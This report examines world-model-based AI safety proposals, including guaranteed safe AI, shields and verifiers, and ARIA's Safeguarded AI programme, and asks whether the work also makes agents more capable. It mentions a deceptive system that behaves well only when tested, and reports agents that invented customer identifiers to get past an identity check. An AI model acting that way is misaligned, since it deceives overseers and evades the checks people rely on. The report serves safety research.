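# World-model-based AI safety proposals and their usefulness for building capable agents

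## What a world model is and why it serves both safety and agents

A world model predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. In a self-driving car, for example, it might estimate where the surrounding traffic will be if the car brakes now. Several AI safety proposals, which aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, rely on a world model. If it can predict what an AI system's action will do, people or software can identify harmful actions and block them beforehand. Guaranteed safe AI, for instance, combines a world model with a precise safety requirement and a procedure for checking whether the AI system meets it. Yann LeCun's objective-driven architecture puts the model inside an agent, which picks the actions whose predicted results best meet its objectives. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would use a world model without making the system an agent.

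An agent can also use a world model's predictions to plan. Software that can predict a crash can usually predict an on-time delivery too, and many companies develop world models to help agents plan. Research funded as safety work may therefore make AI agents more capable, and it isn't obvious how to classify it.

### What counts as a world model

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes that complaint alongside LeCun's short definition: something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". In symbols, a world model estimates

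$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next state, given the present state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$.

The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this narrow sense with a broad one that includes general-purpose simulators and, more contentiously, video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Planning and safety checking both depend on predicting what an action will lead to. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a video model trained on footage without any record of actions averages over whatever the people in the footage tended to do. This limits its use for planning, and it limits checking just as much, since checking requires predicting what happens if the robot turns left.

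*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world models from policies and value functions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in a given situation, and a value function summarises expected future reward as a single number. The distinction matters in practice because only a world model predicts events that can be checked against a rule.

People can write a world model by hand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators as cases where engineers and scientists already do so, and they think this route gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions. The alternative is to learn the model from data. In the simplest case that means counting, as Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

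$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s'} n(s,a,s')},$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times state $s'$ followed action $a$ in state $s$. A table of counts grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, so larger systems fit a neural network instead.

Mixed models are also common. A language model can write the simulation program and human experts can audit it, or engineers can combine exact equations for a robot's sensors with a learned model of the pedestrians around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that writing models by hand will be enough for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems. If they are right, a safety model of advanced AI will need learned components for much of what it has to cover. Builders of agents also want methods for learning accurate models.

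### Reinforcement learning, with and without a model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each step, the agent observes the state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward over time. A delivery robot might earn a point for each parcel it delivers on time.

Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts the policy straight from such experience. The robot tries routes, and the choices that earned points become more likely. No part of the system has to predict explicitly where a given turn leads. Model-based reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward by using a model of its environment to plan or to practise. For Moerland and colleagues, the mark of a model is reversible access: the software can return to the same junction as often as it needs to and try a different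 turn each time, whereas a robot that has driven into a bollard has to carry on from there. (They reserve the name "model-based" for methods that also store a learned policy or value function. Zhu draws the line more loosely, and the looser usage is the convenient one here.)

Planning at decision time is the more intuitive use of a model. The planner, the part of an agent that searches for good actions, uses the model to predict where candidate sequences of actions would lead and picks the one whose predicted result scores best. In the usual version, called model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes what happened and plans again. Language-model agents now do something similar. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent on text-based tasks proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the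 agent would observe after each, and a further estimate gives the value of the resulting state.

The other use is practice in imagination, in which the agent trains on experience simulated by the model, either before it acts or between actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991. In the better-known *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a game built on *Doom*, then moved the policy to the actual game. A policy trained this way may never use the model again, though Wang and colleagues note that it can retain the model's biases. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) found that modern forms of decision-time planning did as well as practice in imagination or better.

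Wang and colleagues list one more use, which they call model-mediated evaluation, where the model simulates a plan or policy without issuing any actions itself, so that someone can judge the plan or policy. Checking an AI system's actions for safety is an example of this use.

### One table for a planner and a gatekeeper

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, and its world model predicts this for each:

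| Route | Arrives on time | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 99% | 8% |
| Standard | 95% | 3% |
| Slow | 80% | 0.1% |

(Most of the collisions must be minor. On the fast route, at least 7% of runs hit something and still arrive on time.)

A planner that maximises punctuality takes the fast route. Over 1,000 deliveries, the model predicts 990 parcels on time and 80 collisions. We can put a gatekeeper between the robot and the street to let through only the actions that pass a check. Its safety specification, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, limits the chance of a collision to 1% per delivery. Its verifier, the procedure that does the checking, compares the routes' collision chances of 8%, 3% and 0.1% with that limit and passes only the slow route. The model then predicts 800 parcels on time and one collision over 1,000 deliveries.

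The planner and the gatekeeper use the same table, so making it more accurate helps both. Suppose most of the collisions on the standard route were caused by roadworks that have since finished, and the true rate is now 0.6%. With the corrected table, the gatekeeper also passes the standard route, and the robot can be punctual 15 percentage points more often while staying within the limit. Or suppose a drawbridge makes the fast route punctual only 90% of the time. Even a planner with no gatekeeper then switches to the standard route, which is more punctual and less dangerous. If instead the slow route's true collision rate is 2%, the gatekeeper correctly stops passing any route, although this is bad for deliveries.

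Researchers build gatekeepers of this kind for reinforcement learning and call them shields. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes a shield as blocking or overruling actions that are unsafe within the assumed model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal result that covers both safety and the agent's performance. Its shield uses a learned model and guarantees safety with high confidence throughout training. As the model improves, the shield restricts the agent less and the agent's reward converges to the optimum.

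### What each side has to add

Turning the gatekeeper's table into an agent requires adding a score and a search. The score ranks predicted outcomes, and here it is a single column of the table. The search finds the action that scores best. With three routes, that means reading three rows. With twenty junctions and a choice of left or right at each, there are just over a million routes. The search is then much harder, but general planning methods can tackle it once they have a model.

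The score is also easy to change. Moerland and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Atkeson and Santamaria changed the reward in a pendulum task after 100 trials. The model-based learner adapted much faster, with less new data, because the pendulum's dynamics had not changed. Similarly, a model built only to check for collisions could be reused to plan for punctuality, provided it also predicts arrival times.

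Unlike a planner alone, the checker needs a risk limit and a way to enforce it. The limit has to specify the period it covers, because at a 0.1% collision risk per trip, eleven trips on the slow route carry a combined risk above 1%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* describes a formal version of this problem, in which a shield can permit two actions that are each acceptable where they occur, even though a policy that takes both exceeds the overall limit. Enforcement can be simple. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world, then masks the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In one test, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, this kept the agent a minimum distance from lava tiles.

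An agent and its safety mechanism can use the same learned world model. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes shields that run an agent's policy up to fifteen steps ahead in a learned world model and override an action that leads to unavoidable danger. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) adds a shield to DreamerV2, an agent that learns its behaviour from experience simulated by its world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes designing one learned model from the start to support both efficient planning and safety guarantees.

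### Where their needs part

A planner and a checker need a world model to be accurate about different things. If the figures in the table are right, about twenty runs of each route will usually show that the fast one beats the slow one on punctuality. Being 95% confident that the slow route's collision rate is under 1% takes about 300 collision-free runs. A punctuality planner would work just as well without the collision column, and some successful models do leave out everything the task doesn't reward. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts only what its search needs. Wang and colleagues warn that a model sufficient for the task may omit facts that safety depends on.

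A checker also has to detect when its table no longer applies. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may learn that poor visibility goes along with collisions without representing what would happen if visibility itself got worse. A checker whose figures come from clear days needs to predict that effect when fog comes in. A planner does too, to a degree, but its errors in fog may only cause a delay. Work on rare harms, causal structure and the limits of a model's validity should therefore favour the checker over the planner more than work on average accuracy does. The checker and planner can also use separate models. Moerland and colleagues describe a 2013 design that uses one model to choose how to explore and a second, with uncertainty bounds, to verify that the choice is safe.

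There is also a case that capable agents end up with a world model whether or not anyone supplies one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned one, and that an algorithm can recover it from the agent's choices. Take an agent that achieves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible success rate on goals with up to $n$ sub-goals. For a transition with true probability $P$, the recovered estimate is off by at most

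$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.04$, the error for an event with probability 80% is at most about 8 percentage points. For an event with probability 0.1%, it is at most 0.65 points, which is more than six times the probability itself. A very competent agent could therefore predict what usually happens but be very wrong about how often a rare accident occurs.

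The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from a partly random agent is less accurate. Neither result shows that an agent uses its model to plan. If capable agents learn the common transitions anyway, a safety project that supplies those transitions may help agent builders less than it appears to. But Richens and colleagues also see their theorem as a reason to build explicitly model-based agents, and anyone who follows that advice will want the safety project's methods.

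### Dual-use work and the safety label

In this report, work is dual-use if it helps make AI safer and also helps make AI agents more capable. The route table is dual-use by this definition, but the 1% limit hardly is.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general AI capability that safety-motivated work causes as a side effect. World models are one of the paper's examples of how safety and capability are linked, because a better world model makes an agent more capable in general and can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask that safety research improve safety more than it would have improved by default.

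That comparison concerns counterfactual impact, which is how much a project changes what would have happened without it. If the delivery company would have surveyed the three routes anyway to speed up its parcels, a safety team that surveys them at the same time barely speeds up the robots or improves safety, unless it records collisions that the company would have ignored, which would help safety.

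Safety-adjacent work is related to AI safety or may help it, but its main product is something else, such as a general simulator that a safety team happens to use.

This leaves two questions open about the proposals that rest on world models. Does progress on them mainly advance model-based agents, and should it be called safety work? Answering no to the first does not settle the second, because a project might do nothing for agent builders and still have too little to do with safety to count as safety work.

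## Guaranteed safe AI: which of its parts help agent builders

Guaranteed safe AI would put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and everything the system could affect. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the framework in May 2024 because they thought testing alone could never give enough confidence in such a system. Testers can miss a flaw, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test. They compare the problem to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade.

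The proposal defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't predict an effect exactly, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside, as long as the verifier can check what the system proposes to do.

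### From a proposed dose to a certificate

Suppose an AI system sets the doses for an insulin pump. In this made-up example, the patient's blood glucose is 10 mmol/L, and the safety specification requires it to stay at 4 or above for the next four hours. The AI proposes six units.

The world model supplies ranges. Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 0.8 and 1.4, and lunch raises it by between 0 and 4, where zero covers the case in which the patient skips lunch. The verifier looks for the worst combination:

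$$10 + 0 - 6 \times 1.4 = 1.6.$$

This is far below 4, so there is no certificate and the gatekeeper blocks the dose. The AI then proposes four units, and the worst case is $10 - 4 \times 1.4 = 4.4$. The verifier issues a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small trusted program can check with little computation. The gatekeeper runs that check and releases the dose. Here the certificate is one line of arithmetic. For a complicated controller, the proof may be very hard to find, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one.

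The safer dose can leave the patient's glucose higher than necessary. At the middle of both ranges, four units leave it at 7.6, whereas six would have brought it down to a healthy 5.4.

The guarantee also holds only relative to the model. If the patient has been exercising and each unit lowers glucose by 2, the certified dose can lower glucose to a dangerous level of 2. A faulty sensor can cause similar harm. If the true starting level is 8, the dose could lower it to 2.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors can also arise in observing, remembering or carrying out an action.

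Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, that is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also want monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup controller that can take over when the two diverge.

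### A scale that planners would order differently

The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Scale | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
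| Safety specification | 0–7 | 1: a pool of human judges | 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0–10 | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where a finite amount of checking yields a known bound.

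Someone who wants a stronger agent would rank the world models differently. A planner can use the level 1 black-box simulator as it is, provided that its predictions are good. Auditing the model to reach level 3 may correct some errors, but much of the work goes toward clarifying its assumptions for people, which planning doesn't require. Level 5 has no model to plan with. The most dual-use models are therefore near the bottom of this scale, where they contribute least to a guarantee.

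### World models transfer most directly

For systems too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues propose having a language model write the simulation, or training a neural network to learn a probability distribution over many theories that fit the data. The network could then report low confidence where the theories' predictions differ. Both methods would be valuable to an agent builder. An agent that can produce a decent simulation of an unfamiliar warehouse can test plans before it moves anything, and one that can tell where its theories' predictions differ has a good idea of what to investigate next.

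The framework can also include an automated planner that searches for plans that both reach a goal and satisfy the safety specification. The paper calls such planners "self-verifying". In the insulin example, the planner would search only among doses of up to about 4.3 units, the largest that passes the check.

People are the hardest thing to model. The paper concedes that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour "itself would constitute an AGI system", meaning one with general human-level intelligence. It instead proposes describing a set of things a person might do, without estimating how likely each one is, and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. The lunch range, for example, protects a patient who skips lunch but gives a planner little help in predicting whether the patient will. Work on such cautious ranges therefore helps the checker much more than the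 planner, while work on predicting people accurately would help both.

A world model's usefulness to agent builders also depends on whether it is narrow and auditable. An exact model of one insulin pump improves agents that dose insulin and hardly any others. But a narrow model can still support a very capable agent. The rules of chess are a tiny, perfectly auditable world model, and programs that search through it play far better than any human.

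A large library of audited world models could also be useful training material for agents, even if each model covers very little. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes world models written as programs, which are accepted only if they exactly reproduce a declared set of rules. An agent can practise in such a world and plan with the same program, without the errors that a learned model accumulates over a long simulation. Any remaining errors come from the declared rules or from how the agent perceives its situation. Fine-tuning a language model on experience from many of these worlds also improved its performance in unseen worlds from the same domain. So far, this works only where someone can write down the rules.

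### Specifications transfer less

Most handwritten safety limits rule out actions without giving an agent any new ability. For example, an agent can't learn how to treat diabetes from a rule that blood glucose mustn't fall below 4 mmol/L.

The specification at the top of the scale, by contrast, is a complete account of what people want, which a planner could adopt as its goal. Reward learning, one of the routes the paper considers, infers people's preferences from data and could make an assistant more useful as well as safer. The paper requires that a safety specification, unlike an ordinary reward, be possible to satisfy completely. Once an agent has met it, the agent has no reason to push for more, as it would if it earned extra reward for every extra parcel or sale.

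Better planners also make safety specifications harder to write. If a rule measures harm by a rough proxy, a strong planner is more likely to find actions that satisfy the proxy and still hurt someone. Most of the extra work this creates is of no use to agent builders.

### A verifier can filter plans and train planners

A verifier seems at first to offer an agent only refusals. But a refusal is also feedback, and feedback can improve performance.

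*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to write plans for simple robot tasks, such as stacking blocks or ferrying cars. An automatic checker scored every plan. Plans that broke a safety rule always scored lower than plans that attempted an impossible action, and those scored lower than safe plans that missed their goal.

The largest of these models succeeded on 87% of test problems across four domains after training on worked examples. Further training with the checker's score as the reward raised this to 95.5%. Of the 8.5-point gain, 3.5 points came from fewer safety violations and 5 from fewer ordinary mistakes, mostly attempts at actions that weren't possible at that stage. More than half of the gain was therefore in general planning ability, and a developer with no interest in safety could use the same training method with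 other rules.

Filtering also helped. When software detected errors in a plan and had the model try again, the untrained model's success rate rose from 1% to 25%, and the trained model's from 95.5% to 97.5%. Filtering can only select from the plans a model generates, so the untrained model still failed 75% of the time.

Advances in agents also help verifiers. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described formal proof as a heavy burden even for fairly simple properties of software, because it took highly specialised labour. They hoped to automate it with AI that knew mathematics and computer science but little about the outside world, but general-purpose models did so first. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models can complete proofs about systems software written in Rust, a programming language. On its 849 main tasks, success ranged from 17% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 94% for Anthropic's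 Claude Opus 4.5, which cost about $14 per task. A project that now improves automated proof may therefore add little to what agent builders already have. World models and specifications that are worth proving something about are still scarce.

### SafePlanBench and what followed it

Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan, a co-author of the framework paper, set out to test the approach on agents built from language models. Manifund's *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark* describes their method. A language model translates a user's request into PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes. A conventional planning program then searches for a plan that reaches the goal without breaking the safety constraints. The PDDL file is, in effect, a narrow world model that people can read.

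Their benchmark, SafePlanBench, generates problems in which a robot moves between rooms and picks up or drops objects. The generator can vary the number of objects, rooms and safety constraints. The researchers planned to compare their method with language models that plan unaided, and to test whether models break some types of constraint more often because those constraints are computationally harder.

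Early runs suggested that the method kept agents safe even under adversarial attack, but Manifund gives no success rates, so it's unclear how many fewer tasks the agents completed as a result. Martinez Suñé has since made the project part of work funded by a grant from the UK research agency ARIA, and SafePlanBench in its original form is no longer the focus. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the grant as active.

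The project did lead to a theoretical result. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, showed that an ordinary by-product of reinforcement learning can serve as a proof certificate. Take a robot that has to reach a charger and stay there, and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the charger. Rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay. The value function $V$, the expected total of these discounted rewards, is then 10 at the charger, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting it from the maximum gives

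$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(s), \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

which is 0, 1 and 1.9 at the same three places. $W$ drops at each step towards the charger and can't go below zero, so the robot must arrive. If the robot's movements are partly random, it is enough that $W$ drops by some minimum amount on average. A checker can confirm this by comparing each state with the states that may come next, for which it needs the transition probabilities from the world model.

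Abate and colleagues proved the result for a broad class of requirements and tested it on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly. Reinforcement learning agents often estimate a value function anyway, so agent research could supply safety evidence here with little extra work. The theorem doesn't make the agent better at reaching the charger.

Several later systems show more clearly how checking affects an agent's performance. Nguyen's *VerAct* has a language model propose actions and a symbolic program check them against explicit limits, such as a maximum dose of medication. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents completed 80.1% of tasks and violated no constraints. Safeguards that relied on generated code achieved only 15.4%. Asking language models to verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they got the order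 of events wrong or made arithmetic errors.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for small language models handling airline and retail requests. The verifier stopped many forbidden actions, but the blocked agents seldom found a permitted way to finish the task. Some invented customer identifiers to get past an identity check. The verifier was the same small language model as the agent, with different instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about symbolic checkers. It does show that an agent needs some skill to respond usefully to a refusal.

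Newer designs check the whole plan before any of it runs. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* presents 200 scenarios in four domains, including insulin delivery and autonomous vehicles. A simulator tests each plan and sends unsafe ones back for a limited number of repairs. *Soteria* (2026) uses the program verifier Dafny to prove that a plan follows policy and can always advance towards an end. The second check would be useful even for a purely commercial agent. *SeerGuard* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict what an agent's next action on a phone will do, so that software can block risky actions. An agent could use similar predictions to choose its next tap.

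All of the symbolic methods depend on a correct formal description. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found none that provided formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. Results vary a lot with the domain, and small models have since reached 98% or more on textbook puzzles. But when a translation leaves out a constraint, the planner can produce a provably correct plan for the wrong problem. Better translation would fix this and also help any agent that takes instructions in ordinary language.

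### Is an adequate world model within reach?

Critics including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that adequate world models are achievable. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper, has defended it against objections of this kind, and the paper already contains some of the replies.

Dickson stresses that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the physical world, and that a living body or a city has far more detail than anyone could describe or measure. The reply is that the description needn't be exact or complete as long as its ranges contain the true values. One can establish that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 1.4 without modeling every cell in the patient. This answers the demand for complete data, but someone still has to justify the figure of 1.4 for this patient on this day, including after exercise.

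Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible because an AI system that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a model good enough for planning may not be good enough for certification. As the theorem of Richens and colleagues illustrates, an agent can succeed at many tasks while its implied estimates of rare events are badly wrong. Its model may also be impossible for people to audit. The argument does support the claim that good models for planning are possible, which is what matters to agent builders.

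Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also considers it unrealistic to expect cautious ranges to be narrow enough to be useful, and remarks that nobody would need to monitor a system if its guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the model, so monitoring is needed to check whether the model still holds. The system may also need to guarantee only that a simple backup controller could still recover if it took over within the next couple of steps, which is often much easier to prove than safety for an entire task.

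The objection about switching domains is harder to dismiss. An AI system that negotiates contracts lacks an insulin pump's small set of variables and backup mode, and there is no obvious safe state to return to once it has talked someone into a bad agreement. If the world model allows for every way a person might react, few conversations will pass the check, but if it rules some reactions out, the guarantee depends on a theory of psychology that nobody can currently prove.

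This limits how much valuable work the method covers. Ammann replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't have to solve every problem to be worth funding. The paper's examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and replacements for buggy software in critical infrastructure. A few such areas could account for a large share of the possible harm even if they make up little of the economy. But a company that sells a general assistant would still have to release most of the assistant's abilities without a certificate.

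### Good enough to plan with

One example offered in the framework's defence is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, so the engineers used an approximation that added three springs. This was good enough for the robot to play well against people, although the approximation had no certified limit on its error. The example is weak evidence for guarantees, but much better evidence that a model can be useful to an agent long before it can be used to certify one.

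The insulin pump shows how large the difference can be. Suppose researchers know that a unit lowers glucose by 1.1 on average, but can only establish that the effect is between 0.4 and 3. The planner uses the average and still proposes six units. The checker can now pass at most two, because at the strongest possible effect two units would lower glucose to $10 - 2 \times 3 = 4$. With an ordinary lunch, two units leave glucose at 9.8, so the pump barely treats the patient. A manufacturer would be tempted to keep the model and drop the gatekeeper.

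A project that stops halfway through learning a broad world model could therefore help agent builders without delivering any guarantee. A project that audits a narrow model of insulin delivery poses much less of this risk, since even complete success would do little for agents in other domains. Projects that start with a learned model and then work on bounding its errors fall in between. The model's early predictions may help planners, but most of the later work helps only the checker.

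## ARIA's cancelled £18m award for machine learning

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice through its £59m Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA planned to give £18m of that to a single organisation, which would adapt advanced AI models to write world models, check plans against them and train agents that pass the checks. It cancelled the award in late 2025, before choosing a recipient, because the programme's director had come to expect many of these abilities to be developed without ARIA's money.

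### The original plan

That director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper that proposed guaranteed safe AI. When The Next Web (2024) reported the programme's launch in April 2024, the plan was to demonstrate gatekeepers in one field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI* that a gatekeeper would require proof, which testing can't supply, that the chance of harm stays within a limit across a whole range of starting conditions. In one sample specification, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

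Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each of which was supposed to refute a common objection:

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications |
| 2. Machine Learning | AI that provably meets a specification couldn't compete economically | A trained controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation and copes better with adverse events |
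| 3. Applications | Nobody would use such AI | A working deployment in an organisation |

The most ambitious hope was an international agreement to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple modelled this as a game between rival developers or states. Under the model's assumptions, each would do best to keep the agreement if the others did, provided that two conditions held. The gatekeeper route had to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI within 15 years, and in the meantime it had to deliver more than 5% of the economic value that unconstrained AI could. The agreement therefore depended on safe agents being useful enough to give rivals a reason to wait.

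### Four research objectives

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals that opened on 2 April, lists four objectives for the machine-learning team. ARIA describes them as interdependent and asks applicants not to tackle them separately. Each one nevertheless combines work that any builder of model-based agents might do with work that mainly serves safety:

| Objective | Ordinary model-based agent research | Specific to safety |
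|---|---|---|
| World-modelling | Predicting the effects of actions; defining success at a task | Making the model auditable; writing safety specifications |
| Coherent reasoning | Drawing conclusions from a world model quickly | Making those conclusions reliable enough for a guarantee |
| Safety verification | Automated proof search | Limiting the chance of harm and rejecting plans that exceed the limit |
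| Policy training | Training an agent to do its task well | Finite-horizon guarantees; a backup policy |

The team would have trained AI assistants to help experts describe a system formally. Dalrymple suggests having the assistants extract physical quantities from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, turn scientific papers into mathematical models, and discuss each part of a model with a person, much as programmers review one another's code. The world-modelling objective also covers specifying what counts as success at a task, which would give a planner a score to maximise.

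Coherent reasoning is probably the most dual-use of the four. A grid with 30 power lines, each either working or broken, has more than a billion possible combinations, too many to check each time someone wants to know the risk of a blackout. ARIA proposes two shortcuts. In amortised inference, a neural network learns in advance to estimate the answers to such questions. In the other, a neural network guides a conventional search towards the combinations that matter most. Either could help find the cheapest way to run the grid as well as the most likely way for it to fail.

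For safety verification, the call allows proof certificates, but also amortised inference whose estimates are only guaranteed to become correct as computing power grows without limit. The latter falls short of the original framework paper's standard for a strong guarantee. Better proof search would be useful well beyond safety, but a limit on the chance of a blackout would not.

Policy training is closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, and ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* called an earlier version "Guaranteed RL Policy training". The agent should perform well and come with a finite-horizon guarantee, which covers a limited time ahead. When verification fails, a backup policy takes over that performs the task less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations.

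Dalrymple describes one way to arrange this. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Imagine an agent that charges a large battery, which mustn't get hotter than 60°C. A minute of fast charging heats it by at most 4 degrees. If the backup then stops the charging and turns on the cooling, the temperature can rise by up to 3 more degrees before it falls. At 52°C, the worst case is

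$$52 + 4 + 3 = 59,$$

so the agent may charge for another minute. If the battery then reaches 55°C, the worst case for one more minute is 62°C, and the backup takes over. The battery peaks at 58°C or less. The agent never needs a proof covering the whole day, because each check ensures that the backup will still work at the next one.

Training the agent to charge the battery cheaply is ordinary agent research, whereas the backup and the check before each minute are specific to safety. The two kinds of work can still help each other. Dalrymple also proposes training the agent on situations in which the verifier finds a failure. This could make the agent more competent as well as safer, as a checker's feedback did in *SafeGen-LLM*.

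ARIA wanted the finished agents to beat uncertified ones, such as agents built from language models, on both performance and robustness, so greater capability was part of the plan. The agents were supposed to be specialised, but ARIA wanted a general-purpose method for producing them. A method that could model an unfamiliar system and train a competent agent for it would interest many developers who had no plans to use a gatekeeper.

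### Secrecy and a non-profit host

ARIA's main dual-use concern was misuse. A verifier enforces whatever specification it is given, and Dalrymple warned about a recipe for AI that would "certifiably behave in accordance with arbitrary specifications". Someone planning to sabotage a power grid could, in principle, specify the damage as precisely as the grid's operator specifies a steady supply. Dalrymple expected success in this area to "substantially facilitate AI misuse" while reducing the risk of accidents.

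The machine-learning team would therefore work in a secure environment under strict confidentiality agreements, while researchers on the modelling tools would work in public by default and release open-source code. Dalrymple preferred trade secrets to patents for most of the machine-learning team's inventions. The secrecy was meant to stop the team's results from spreading irreversibly before anyone had weighed the benefits of releasing them against the risks.

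In August 2024, ARIA (2024) was already looking for a single non-profit organisation to do the work. The call for the full grant, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June 2025. It justified strict governance and security by the global significance of the technology and "potential externalities in case of insufficient risk management or security". The two 2025 calls set these conditions:

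- The host had to be a non-profit based in the UK. For-profit companies and universities couldn't host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards, but they could create an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure.
- The board's sole mission had to be ensuring that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity at large.
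- The host needed world-class cybersecurity to prevent leaks of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or of concrete algorithmic ideas.
- It needed a process for reviewing every release, including publications, commercial licences and access to its models.
- Applicants had to find at least £3.6m from other funders, a fifth of ARIA's contribution, conditional on winning the award.

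The application form allowed up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Applicants had to explain, for example, how they would keep the organisation from abandoning its non-profit status and stop its inventions from ending up in a spin-off company.

These rules would have limited capability externalities too, since an agent builder can't copy a method that stays secret. But the host could still license its work after a review, and a leading AI company could set up the host as its affiliate. In the April call, ARIA told such companies that they could expand the market for their AI into several critical infrastructure sectors. The separate board would have had to decide how much of the new capability the parent company could use.

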